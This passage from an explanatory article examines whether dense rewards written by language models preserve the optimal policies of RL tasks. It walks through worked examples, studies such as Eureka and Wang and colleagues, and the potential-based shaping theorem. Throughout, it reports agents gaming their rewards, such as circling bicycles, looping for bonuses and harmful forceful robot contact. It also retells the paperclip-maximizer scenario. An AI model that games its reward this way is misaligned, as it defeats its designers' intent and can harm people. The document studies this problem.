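# Do automatically generated dense rewards preserve the behavior their designers intended?

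## Rewards, optimal policies and what the designer wanted

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher total reward. Researchers have used these methods for board games, robot control and, more recently, the later stages of training large language models.

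For most of the history of reinforcement learning, engineers wrote by hand the rules that turn events into rewards. Language models can now write reward code from a task description, or score what an agent has done, and other agents train on the result. These rewards are often dense, meaning that they give feedback at most steps and not only on success. The extra feedback can make learning much faster, but it can also change which behavior earns the most reward, so that the agent learns to do something its designer didn't intend.

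### A five-cell example

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent moves up or down a column of five cells, and the episode ends when it reaches the top or bottom cell. The three cells between are numbered 1 to 3 from the top. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

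What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. With γ = 0.9, cell 3 is worth 1 because the agent can step down and earn 1 at once. Cell 2 is one step further away, so it is worth 0.9, and cell 1 is worth 0.81. Moving up from cell 3 and coming back adds two steps, which reduces the return from 1 to 0.81. The optimal policy is therefore to move down everywhere. The same backward reasoning works for any Markov decision process and is expressed by Bellman's equation, in which the optimal value V\*(s) is the largest value, over actions a, of the expected R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′).

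The discount factor is also part of the specification. With γ = 1, the reward for reaching the bottom cell is worth the same whenever the agent arrives, so in cell 2 moving up is as good as moving down, and slow policies are optimal along with fast ones. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so no action in cells 1 and 2 is better than another. Murphy calculates that at the more usual γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so arriving sooner is only slightly better.

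Several policies can be optimal under the same reward. A change to the reward has policy invariance, the central property in this subject, if it leaves the whole set of optimal policies the same.

### Sparse rewards, and what a dense one adds

The five-cell reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. This hardly matters in such a short column, because an agent moving at random soon reaches the bottom cell. In a large problem, a random agent may never reach the goal, and until it does, every policy it tries earns the same reward, so it can't tell which ones are better.

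*NFQ2.0* (2025) compares learning with and without shaping on CartPole, a benchmark in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, here after first swinging it up. With the simplest cost function (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed), the agent learned almost nothing in many episodes until the pole happened to reach the target region. After a single visit, costs fell quickly. Adding a shaping term, a reward F that supplements the task reward to guide learning, led the agent to the region and sped up learning substantially. The paper warns that shaping may have unwanted effects on the quality of the learned policy, and it favors the unshaped cost when the main aim is to reach the target fast.

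An agent has to find the reward and then work out which action earned it. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, describes an agent that controlled a simulated bicycle by turning the handlebars and shifting its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. Suppose the agent steers a little one way, a little the other way, back again, and then falls. Some of those moves caused the fall and others may have delayed it, but a single penalty at the end doesn't show which were which, or what the right move would have been. Across 40 agents, it took an average of about 500 falls before an agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 meters. This penalty was at least easy to find, because beginners fall often. A goal some distance down the road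 is much harder to reach by accident.

Discounting can make even a well-designed reward too small to learn from. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) uses fixed-length episodes and gives the robot more reward per step for standing in the finish zone than it can collect while driving. Arriving earlier therefore always increases the total reward, so the robot has a reason to race without an explicit reward for speed. But with γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is discounted to less than one percent of its original value. Far from the finish, the incentive nearly vanishes, so the designers rely on a dense exploration reward to provide the learning signal there.

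So dense rewards have a real job to do. The trouble is that they enter the same sum as everything else. Suppose a designer, hoping to speed up learning in the five-cell column, adds a bonus for every downward step, including the step into the bottom cell. These are the values, with γ = 0.9, of the two moves open to an agent in cell 3, if it acts as well as it can afterwards:

| Bonus per downward step | Step down and finish | Step back up |
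|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.37 |

With the bonus at 0.5, the best plan is to go back up to cell 2, come down for another bonus, and repeat forever. The agent never enters the bottom cell, because that would end the episode and stop the bonuses. Looping becomes the best plan once the bonus exceeds about 0.27. The bonus goes only to moves that the original optimal policy makes, so a person reading the reward code would probably approve it.

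### Intention, task reward and generated reward

The designer's goal, the task reward and the generated reward are distinct. The goal is what the designer has in mind and has perhaps written down as a sentence in English. The task reward is a formal statement of the task that serves as the reference objective. The generated reward is the one the agent trains on. In the column, the designer wants the agent to reach the bottom soon, the task reward gives 1 for getting there, and the generated reward is that reward plus the bonuses.

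Under policy invariance, a policy that is optimal for the generated reward is also optimal for the task reward, but the task reward may still fail to capture what the designer wants. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer example, which Murphy retells, a user rewards an agent for making as many paperclips as possible. The optimal agent may turn the whole world into a paperclip factory, because the user forgot to add constraints such as not killing people. With a dense reward that provably preserves the optimal policy, the agent would still build the factory and would probably learn how to do so sooner.

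In practice, the available reward is often only an imperfect proxy for the intended objective, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of rewards that change during training. One of the review's examples is the reward model that developers fit to people's comparisons of language-model answers. This model reduces a whole response to one number.

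*CycleRL* (2026), which trains a bicycle robot, encountered the same problem. Its reward is a weighted sum of terms for holding the commanded speed and heading, plus a constant reward for every time step the bicycle stays in operation. The designers gave the tracking terms more weight than the survival term so that training would not settle on a "stand-still" policy. This change corrected the objective itself. A theorem about preserving optimal policies could not have supplied the correction, because it would also have preserved the optimal policy for a sum with worse weights.

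Some intentions are awkward to write as a task reward. Murphy's example is shearing a sheep for wool in the video game Minecraft, where a single state or transition may not be enough to tell whether the agent has succeeded. MineDojo, a Minecraft training environment, uses a model trained on paired video and text to score the last several frames of play against a goal in words. This is a sensible way to get a reward, but if the score is the only reward, nothing else states the task. One can then ask whether the score matches the intention, but not whether it preserves the task's optimal policy.

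### Adding to the task reward or replacing it

This is why it matters how a generated reward enters training. Bahrpeyma separates two main cases. In additive shaping, the designer keeps the task reward R and adds a term F. The agent trains on R + F, but R alone still measures its success. This raises the mathematical questions of when a solution to the modified problem also solves the original, and when the modified problem is easier to learn. Theorists have answered the first question for particular kinds of F but know much less about the second, even though designers add F to make learning easier.

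In reward replacement, the agent trains only on a substitute for R. Bahrpeyma writes that invariance with respect to the original task "is not defined" in this case unless an explicit construction relates the substitute to that task. Generated reward programs and reward models that developers retrain from human feedback are both replacement rewards, unless the trainer adds their output to a task reward. For example, if a language model writes a function that scores a robot's progress towards a door, the function is a replacement reward when the trainer uses it alone, but a shaping term when the trainer adds it to a reward for opening the door.

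The review has two further classes. In one, the designer spreads an existing reward over more steps, or scores an episode as if its outcome had been the goal. In the other, the designer leaves the reward unchanged and guides the agent in another way, such as changing which actions it tries. All these labels are Bahrpeyma's own, not standard terms in the field, but the distinction between adding to a reward and replacing it determines whether the classical theorems apply directly.

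Bahrpeyma's "not defined" is perhaps a little strong for the common case where a success check exists, such as a test of whether the door is open, but the trainer does not use it as a reward. Call the check R and the generated reward G. Both are rewards on the same states and actions, so each has its own set of optimal policies, and one can compare the two sets. One can also write G as R + (G − R) and treat the difference as a shaping term. But there is no reason to expect the sets to agree, because G − R will not usually have a form that the theorems cover. If no R exists anywhere, the comparison is impossible. People can still judge the trained agent by eye or with a separate evaluator, and they may well find it bad, but they cannot meaningfully say that it failed to preserve the optimal policy.

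### The bicycle that rode in circles

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when an agent scores well on the reward as written without doing what its designer wanted. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a much-cited early case, in which an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their diagnosis that such behavior was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

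On each lap, the bicycle heads towards the goal for about half the way and away from it for the other half. It earns reward for approaching and loses none for retreating, so every lap earns the same reward again, and the learning algorithm was working correctly when it learned to circle.

Klassen reduces the case to a few states in a row. The agent gets 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for any step that doesn't reach it, plus a bonus of 3 if that step moves toward the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so doing both gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough will collect more than 100, and would eventually collect more than a goal reward of 100,000. Raising the goal reward therefore doesn't fix the problem, although a smaller bonus did in the five-cell column.

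The bicycle and the paperclip factory are both examples of specification gaming, but they have different causes. Randløv and Alstrøm had a good goal, and a reward for reaching it would have stated it well enough. The progress reward they added caused the failure. A user who rewards the number of paperclips has chosen the wrong objective before anyone adds a further reward. Mathematics can rule out the bicycle kind of failure, and according to Bahrpeyma the bicycle prompted the central result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add a reward for moving between states without changing the optimal policy if that reward is a difference in potential, a number attached to each state. They traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that lack this form.

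Three questions remain about rewards written by language models. When does an added reward term change which policy is optimal? How can designers detect such a change from the reward code and perhaps some recorded behavior? How much specification gaming can they prevent by using only terms that provably preserve the optimal policy, when the task reward may itself be wrong?

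## How language models write dense rewards and how those rewards fail

Most engineers design dense rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. They wrote a function, trained an agent on it, looked at the result and changed the function. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write reward functions and have automated much of the rest of this process.

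### The loop

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system that many later ones follow. The system gives GPT-4 a sentence describing the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward code. The source code shows which variables a reward can use, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. GPT-4 then writes 16 Python functions, each of which computes a numerical reward from the current state. Some crashed, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.

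An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an agent on each working function. The system scores each trained agent with a fitness function F, which is the success rate on 20 of the 29 tasks. It puts the function whose agent scored best back into the prompt, with a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 variations on that function. Each search samples 80 functions over five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. If A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from reward R, the goal is to find the R with the highest F(A(R)).

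On 83% of the tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot, the generated rewards led to better agents than rewards written by the experts who had designed the tasks. The average normalized improvement was 52%, even though the training settings suited the expert rewards.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model a compact description of the environment, written as Python classes, and had it write a reward function. The system runs the function and returns any error messages to the model, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a user watches a video of the agent and types a comment such as "keep the chair standing", and the model rewrites the function. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert ones or better. The system also taught simulated robots six new movements, including a backflip, with success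 rates of 94% to 100% as judged from video. In one case, a four-legged robot instructed to lie down did so the wrong way up. The instruction hadn't specified which way up the torso should be, so the user had to add that.

Both systems need a score or a person to tell good agents from bad ones. LEARN-Opt, which Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) present in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, is meant to work without either, and without source code. The user describes the robot and the objective in words. A language model then proposes ways to measure success and turns them into three programs called analyzers. Each analyzer ranks the trained agents, and the reward with the most votes goes on to the next round.

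On three of five simulated tasks, the best of ten LEARN-Opt runs beat both the best of ten Eureka runs and the simulator's default reward. But the average run of either system did worse than the default reward on every task, so users need many runs and a reliable way to identify the best one. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best runs with metrics they wrote themselves, the kind of human input that LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary.

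*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) expresses 14 methods as settings of one loop and compares six of them, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and evolves new ones from them, was strongest on most groups of tasks, but the other methods performed surprisingly similarly. Only four of 30 design choices clearly helped. Extra rounds helped less and less, probably because most generated functions are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

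### Inside a generated reward

Those weighted sums draw on a small stock of parts. This invented function, for a robot that has to open a door, contains the usual ones:

```python
def reward_fn(action, task_reward, info, state):
    d = info["distance_to_handle"]
    total = task_reward
    total -= 0.1 * d                          # distance penalty
    total += state.get("last_d", d) - d       # progress difference
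    if info["holding_handle"] and not state.get("grasped"):
        total += 0.5                          # milestone bonus, once only
        state["grasped"] = True
    total -= 0.01 * sum(a * a for a in action)    # action cost
    state["last_d"] = d
    return total, state
```

The distance penalty applies at every step, so the total depends on how long the episode lasts as well as on where the arm goes. If failure ends the episode early, the agent may accumulate less penalty by failing quickly than by attempting the task. Some generated code instead uses a positive reward, such as exp(−10d), which is close to 1 near the target. An agent can then collect reward for as long as it stays near the handle, and it stops collecting that reward if opening the door ends the episode.

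The progress difference rewards approaching and penalizes retreating by the same amount, so the agent gains little or nothing from circling the way Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving one unit closer and then back still gains 0.01, because the penalty comes one step later and is discounted. Potential-based shaping, with minus the distance as the potential, would correct for this by multiplying the new distance by the discount factor.

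Without the stored record that the robot has already grasped the handle, the robot could let go and grasp it again for another milestone bonus of 0.5. The action penalty favors gentle movement, which a designer may well want, but if the penalty is high and success is rare, the best policy may be to stand still.

Generated code can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues print a function to illustrate how rewards improve during a search. One of its terms, `angular_velocity_penalty`, is zero while an object turns slowly. It jumps to 1 when the angular speed passes 0.5 and then shrinks exponentially, to 0.08 at a speed of 1.0. Faster spinning above the threshold therefore brings a smaller penalty, the reverse of what the name suggests. Ranking functions by the trained agent's score will reveal a mistake like this only if it lowers that score.

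### Added rewards, replacement rewards and how systems rank them

The invented function starts from the task reward, but many real generated rewards don't. Eureka and the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* withhold the environment's own reward from the language model, and the agent trains on the generated function alone. Where a task score exists, it is used to help choose between candidate functions.

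In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) passed the task reward to the generated function as an input. The interface would let the model ignore this input, but the functions printed in the paper start from the task reward and add bonuses as shaping terms. Wang and colleagues note that their rewards do not guarantee policy invariance, because the added terms need not be potential-based. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, which deals with teams of agents, Urgun and Gungor (2026) used training code that always includes the task reward, and the model writes only the terms added to it.

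| System | Role of the generated reward | What decides between candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Replaces the task reward | Task score of the trained agent |
| Text2Reward | Replaces it | No automatic ranking; a person comments on videos |
| LEARN-Opt | Replaces it | Majority vote of three model-written analyzers |
| RDA, a 2026 system | Replaces it | A vision-language model's rating of images of the agent |
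| Wang and colleagues, grid and reaching tasks | Added to the task reward | No ranking; revision stops at 95% success or after three rounds |
| Wang and colleagues, locomotion tasks | Replaces the default reward | No ranking; up to three revisions |
| Urgun and Gungor | Added to the task reward | Task return of the trained agents |

These measures all evaluate a particular agent after a particular amount of training, not the optimal policy under the generated reward.

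### How often generated rewards fail, and in what way

Most work in this area searches for a reward that scores well, but Wang and colleagues studied why some rewards fail. They used nine tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent sees only the cells near it and may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also used four tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, two in which a robot arm reaches for a target and two that involve running or hopping.

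They compared five conditions:

- the environment's own reward
- a reward from a single call to Claude Haiku 4.5
- a Haiku reward with up to three revisions
- a hand-written reward
- random network distillation, a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

Before each revision, an agent trained briefly (500 episodes in MiniGrid). Haiku then received its old code, the results, any automatic warnings about them, and a fixed list of common mistakes. Final training in MiniGrid lasted 3,000 episodes. Most conditions used ten random seeds, but the revised locomotion rewards used only six.

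Two kinds of failure recurred. In the first, reward flooding, small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing the task. One reward function for DoorKey-8×8, a key-and-door task on a larger grid, gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished the task about 5% of the time. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of such steps is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for success.

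In the other kind of failure, the model misreads the interface. For instance, Haiku would confuse MiniGrid's numbered actions, treating 0 as a direction when it means "turn left", or use an undocumented environment field. A rarer problem was a bonus too small to have any effect.

These are the average success rates in MiniGrid over the last 100 training episodes, in percent:

| Task | Task reward only | One generated reward | Revised reward | Hand-written reward |
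|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

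The large gains are on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the agent rarely succeeds by accident and the subgoals are easy to name. On LavaGap, agents did far worse with the one-shot reward than with no added reward, and revising the reward recovered only part of the loss. Agents also did best on FourRooms without shaping. These losses show that adding a plausible dense reward can hurt performance. They don't prove that the added terms changed the optimal policy, since a reward can also slow learning while leaving the best policy unchanged.

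The one-shot results on DoorKey-8×8 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five generated reward functions and five training seeds. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation, with an interval from 66% to 100%, so it mattered much more than randomness in training.

Revision improved Haiku's reward function in one DoorKey-8×8 run. The initial function gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. If the agent held the key forever, the per-step bonus would add up to a discounted total of 1, four times the bonus for opening the door. The agent succeeded 29% of the time in the trial. Haiku then replaced the per-step bonus with a reward for progress across the grid, which raised success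 to 67%, and larger milestone bonuses raised it to 78%. The final version removed the progress reward and added a penalty for standing still too long, and the agent reached 99% success in full training.

The MuJoCo results were weaker. On the simpler reaching task, one-shot rewards raised success from 65.0% to 77.0%, and on the harder one, revised rewards raised it from 6.5% to 12.8%. Neither running nor hopping improved reliably. In the hopping task, extra training on the default reward raised the return from 453 to 882, while the revised rewards reached 525 at best. The locomotion tasks already come with a dense reward, so a generated one had less to add.

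### Does revision deserve the credit?

Revised rewards were produced with more training episodes, more calls to the model and better instructions than one-shot rewards. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of each difference separately.

Extra training explains little of the improvement from revision. With as many episodes as the whole revision process used, agents trained on the unshaped DoorKey-8×8 reward still succeeded only 4.7% of the time, and those trained on one-shot rewards 57.9%. Another attempt at writing the reward is not enough either. When Haiku received the trial's numbers without warnings or the fixed list of common mistakes, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring only the list raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%, statistically indistinguishable from the full method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from a few lines of general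 advice, which a designer could put in the first prompt.

So Wang and colleagues did that. They gave the one-shot condition the same advice and a complete description of the interface, and repeated the comparison with three models on two tasks. Each pair of runs began with the same generated function. The figures are again success rates in percent, averaged over ten seeds:

| Model | Task | Informed one-shot | After revision | Difference |
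|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 | +15.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | +8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | +15.2 |

None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ten seeds are too few to rule out a real benefit, and the result for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor looks like one. But the jump from 31.2% to 86.7% in the main results reflects both revision and a better prompt.

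Simpler methods also did well. Taking the best of three independent reward functions gave 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. With Haiku and the better prompt, a small search averaged 98.4% and 61.7% on the two tasks, while revision averaged 94.6% and 46.5% with the same number of calls and episodes. Neither difference was statistically clear.

The better prompt, which included the full interface description, did fix one kind of failure. None of the functions that went on to training used undocumented fields or invalid actions, so misreading the interface is partly a documentation problem. Flooding is harder to catch by checking the code because a flooded reward runs exactly as written.

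*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports how often generated rewards fail on 20 tasks for dexterous robot hands. It found that 21.2% of Eureka's rewards gave no useful learning signal and 10.4% led to specification gaming. For URDP, another system that writes rewards, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. Selecting rewards by their agents' success rate should remove most of these, since the agents visibly fail. But it can't remove a reward whose optimal policy is wrong if the trained agents haven't yet found that policy.

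### Why a high score does not establish preservation

Selection is based on F(A(R)), the task score of the policy that training produced, while policy invariance concerns the policies that are optimal under R, whether or not training finds them. The unshaped task reward preserves its own optimal policies by definition, yet training on it led to only 2.3% success on DoorKey-8×8. A search by measured performance would reject it for almost any generated reward that helped the agent reach the goal, including one whose optimal policy is badly wrong.

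The five-cell column shows how a reward search can miss a wrong optimum. With the bonus at 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, looping earned more than finishing. With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent in cell 3 earns 1.50 by finishing at once and 1.36 by going back up first. A search that trained its agents at 0.8 could therefore give this reward a perfect score, and a colleague who reused the reward at 0.9 could get an agent that never finishes. Even at 0.9, an agent that found the bottom cell early and stopped exploring would pass the test.

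For their final results, Ma and colleagues took the best task score among ten checkpoints in each training run. An agent that learned the task and then drifted into exploiting the reward would therefore keep its earlier, higher score.

Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it beats some alternative in the settings where the designer tried it (each a combination of learning algorithm, parameters and environment) but loses to that alternative over a wider range of settings. They tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be not hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

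Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions, ranked the functions by task performance, then changed one setting and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement between rankings was 0.04 to 0.12 for different discount factors and 0.11 for two learning rates. For a set of 107 functions under four learning algorithms, agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. These scores add up performance over all of training, so they partly reflect how fast an agent learned. Even so, a function's rank in one setup is very weak evidence of how well it works in another.

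Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to design a reward for the same task. Among the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in easy layouts, 68% had overfit, meaning they had discarded a function that did much better with some standard algorithm. To check what the submitted rewards specified, Booth and colleagues computed each one's optimal policy directly instead of relying on a trained agent. For 53% of participants, that policy failed the task in at least one layout. Most of the failures appeared only when food and water were far apart. In the easiest layouts, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% in the hardest.

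The usual mistake was to rate how good each state is and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. This ranking looks reasonable, but the optimal policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns about 0.3 per step. Food can be nine steps away, and the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty over that distance, after which it loses 1 per step until it gets back to the water. The participants were people working in a single grid world, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. But a language model that writes a reward, sees a score and revises is doing what they did, with many more attempts and so more chances to overfit.

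Urgun and Gungor found similar problems in generated rewards for Overcooked, a game in which two simulated cooks prepare soup together. They began with the game's hand-written bonuses, which the simulator adds to the task reward. One of these gives 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even if no customer wants it. In 150 test episodes, the agents delivered 407 soups, all worthless, and 386 of them contained one onion instead of the required three. Keeping the task reward in the sum did not prevent this specification gaming.

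GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model, then repaired the bonuses using measurements of which actions they favored. One early candidate penalized both cooking and picking up bad soup, which removed the unintended incentive, but its agents earned no task return. Another still gave 0.01 more for picking up bad soup than for standing still, and its agents earned a task return of 110.7. The search compared candidates only by task return, so it kept the second one and based the next round on it. The 0.01 gap may be harmless, since a preference over one step doesn't determine which policy is optimal, but the search would have kept the candidate either way. The model later removed the gap. In a separate foraging task, the winners of two of the three searches no longer beat the starting reward once results from a second random seed were included.

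If a designer wants one good policy, has tested it well and will never train it further, the optimum of the reward that produced it is irrelevant. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces this argument to 2009 work by Singh, Lewis and Barto, who held that the best reward for a particular learner need not be the measure its designer cares about. Cardenoso and Caarls likewise distinguish between finding a good policy and finding a good reward function. On some of their tasks, a reward did much better with the random seed used in the search than with four new seeds. I accept the argument for a single finished policy, but it does not apply to someone who reuses the reward, trains for longer or switches to a stronger algorithm.

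Repeating the loop doesn't seem to bring the reward closer to the task either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reward, ignoring potential-based differences. On ten manipulation tasks, the average distance rose slightly over five rounds for all four methods tested. Distance was also nearly uncorrelated with performance (−0.08). Rewards some distance apart can still share an optimal policy, so these results don't prove a violation, but the search clearly improved agents without recovering the benchmark's reward.

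An agent can also do well on the score used for selection without behaving as the designer wants. Two of the benchmark's authors rated how natural trained agents looked in videos. On walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's own reward allowed this behavior, so a generated reward with the same optimal policies would have allowed it too.

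## Why one form of added reward cannot change the optimal policy

An agent stands in cell B. It can finish, which earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, or step back to cell A, which earns nothing. From A it can only step forward into B again, which also earns nothing. The best policy is to finish at once. Suppose a designer who wants agents to reach B quickly adds a bonus b for every step from A into B.

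An agent that moves back and forth forever now collects the bonus on every second step. Starting from B, this is worth

γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb / (1 − γ²).

Finishing is still worth 1, so looping is worth more once b exceeds (1 − γ²)/γ. This threshold is 0.211 at γ = 0.9 and 0.020 at γ = 0.99. A bonus of 0.2 is therefore harmless at γ = 0.9, where endless looping is worth 0.95. With the same reward code at γ = 0.99, looping is worth 9.95 and the optimal agent never finishes.

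Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), give a soccer version. The designer rewards a robot for scoring goals and adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates", touching the ball again and again without trying to score. Parr notes that balancing the two rewards by hand is difficult. We can calculate how large b may be in the two-cell example only because the task is tiny, and nobody knows the threshold in advance for a robot hand in a simulator.

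### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues found a kind of added reward that needs no such balancing. Choose any potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward for every move from s to s′. The theorem is that R + F has exactly the same optimal policies as R, whatever the transition probabilities and whatever the task reward.

The proof is short. Along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted shaping terms add up to

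[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task goes on forever, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If episodes end, the designer can remove that term by setting the potential of terminal states to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies remain optimal. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel along every possible sequence and therefore on average.

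In the two-cell example, let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.3 and the terminal potential be 0. Stepping from A into B now earns an extra 0.27, almost as much as a bonus of 0.3. But leaving B reduces the reward by 0.3, whether the agent finishes or steps back to A. From B, finishing at once earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.70, while looping once and then finishing earns −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.81 × 0.7 = 0.51.

| Plan, starting in B | Task reward only | With a bonus of 0.3 | With the potential-based term |
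|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Loop once, then finish | 0.81 | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Loop forever | 0.00 | 1.42 | −0.30 |

Each number in the last column is 0.3 lower than the task reward alone, so finishing still beats one loop by 0.19. The bonus column has the opposite ranking.

Klassen applies the same fix to the row of states that stood in for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. Each state's potential is 3 higher than that of the state behind it, up to the state next to the goal. A step forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2, as it did with the bonus, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4 instead of −1. Going forward and back therefore loses 2, the same as with no added reward.

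The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move an object against gravity depends on its starting and ending heights, not on the path. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes this analogy precise by building a version of vector calculus that includes the discount factor. In this calculus, potential-based shaping is a gradient, and its discounted sum along an endless path depends only on the starting point.

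Bahrpeyma warns that a loop can sometimes earn a positive shaping reward. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to a goal, and γ = 0.99. An agent that stands still ten units away receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. Over an endless episode, these rewards add up to 10 after discounting. An agent that walks straight to the goal also collects 10 in discounted shaping reward, and it earns the task reward as well. Someone who checks generated code by looking for positive rewards on idle steps would wrongly reject this shaping term.

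Klassen's slides give a second proof, which works action by action. The action value Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of Bellman's equation and rearranging gives

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

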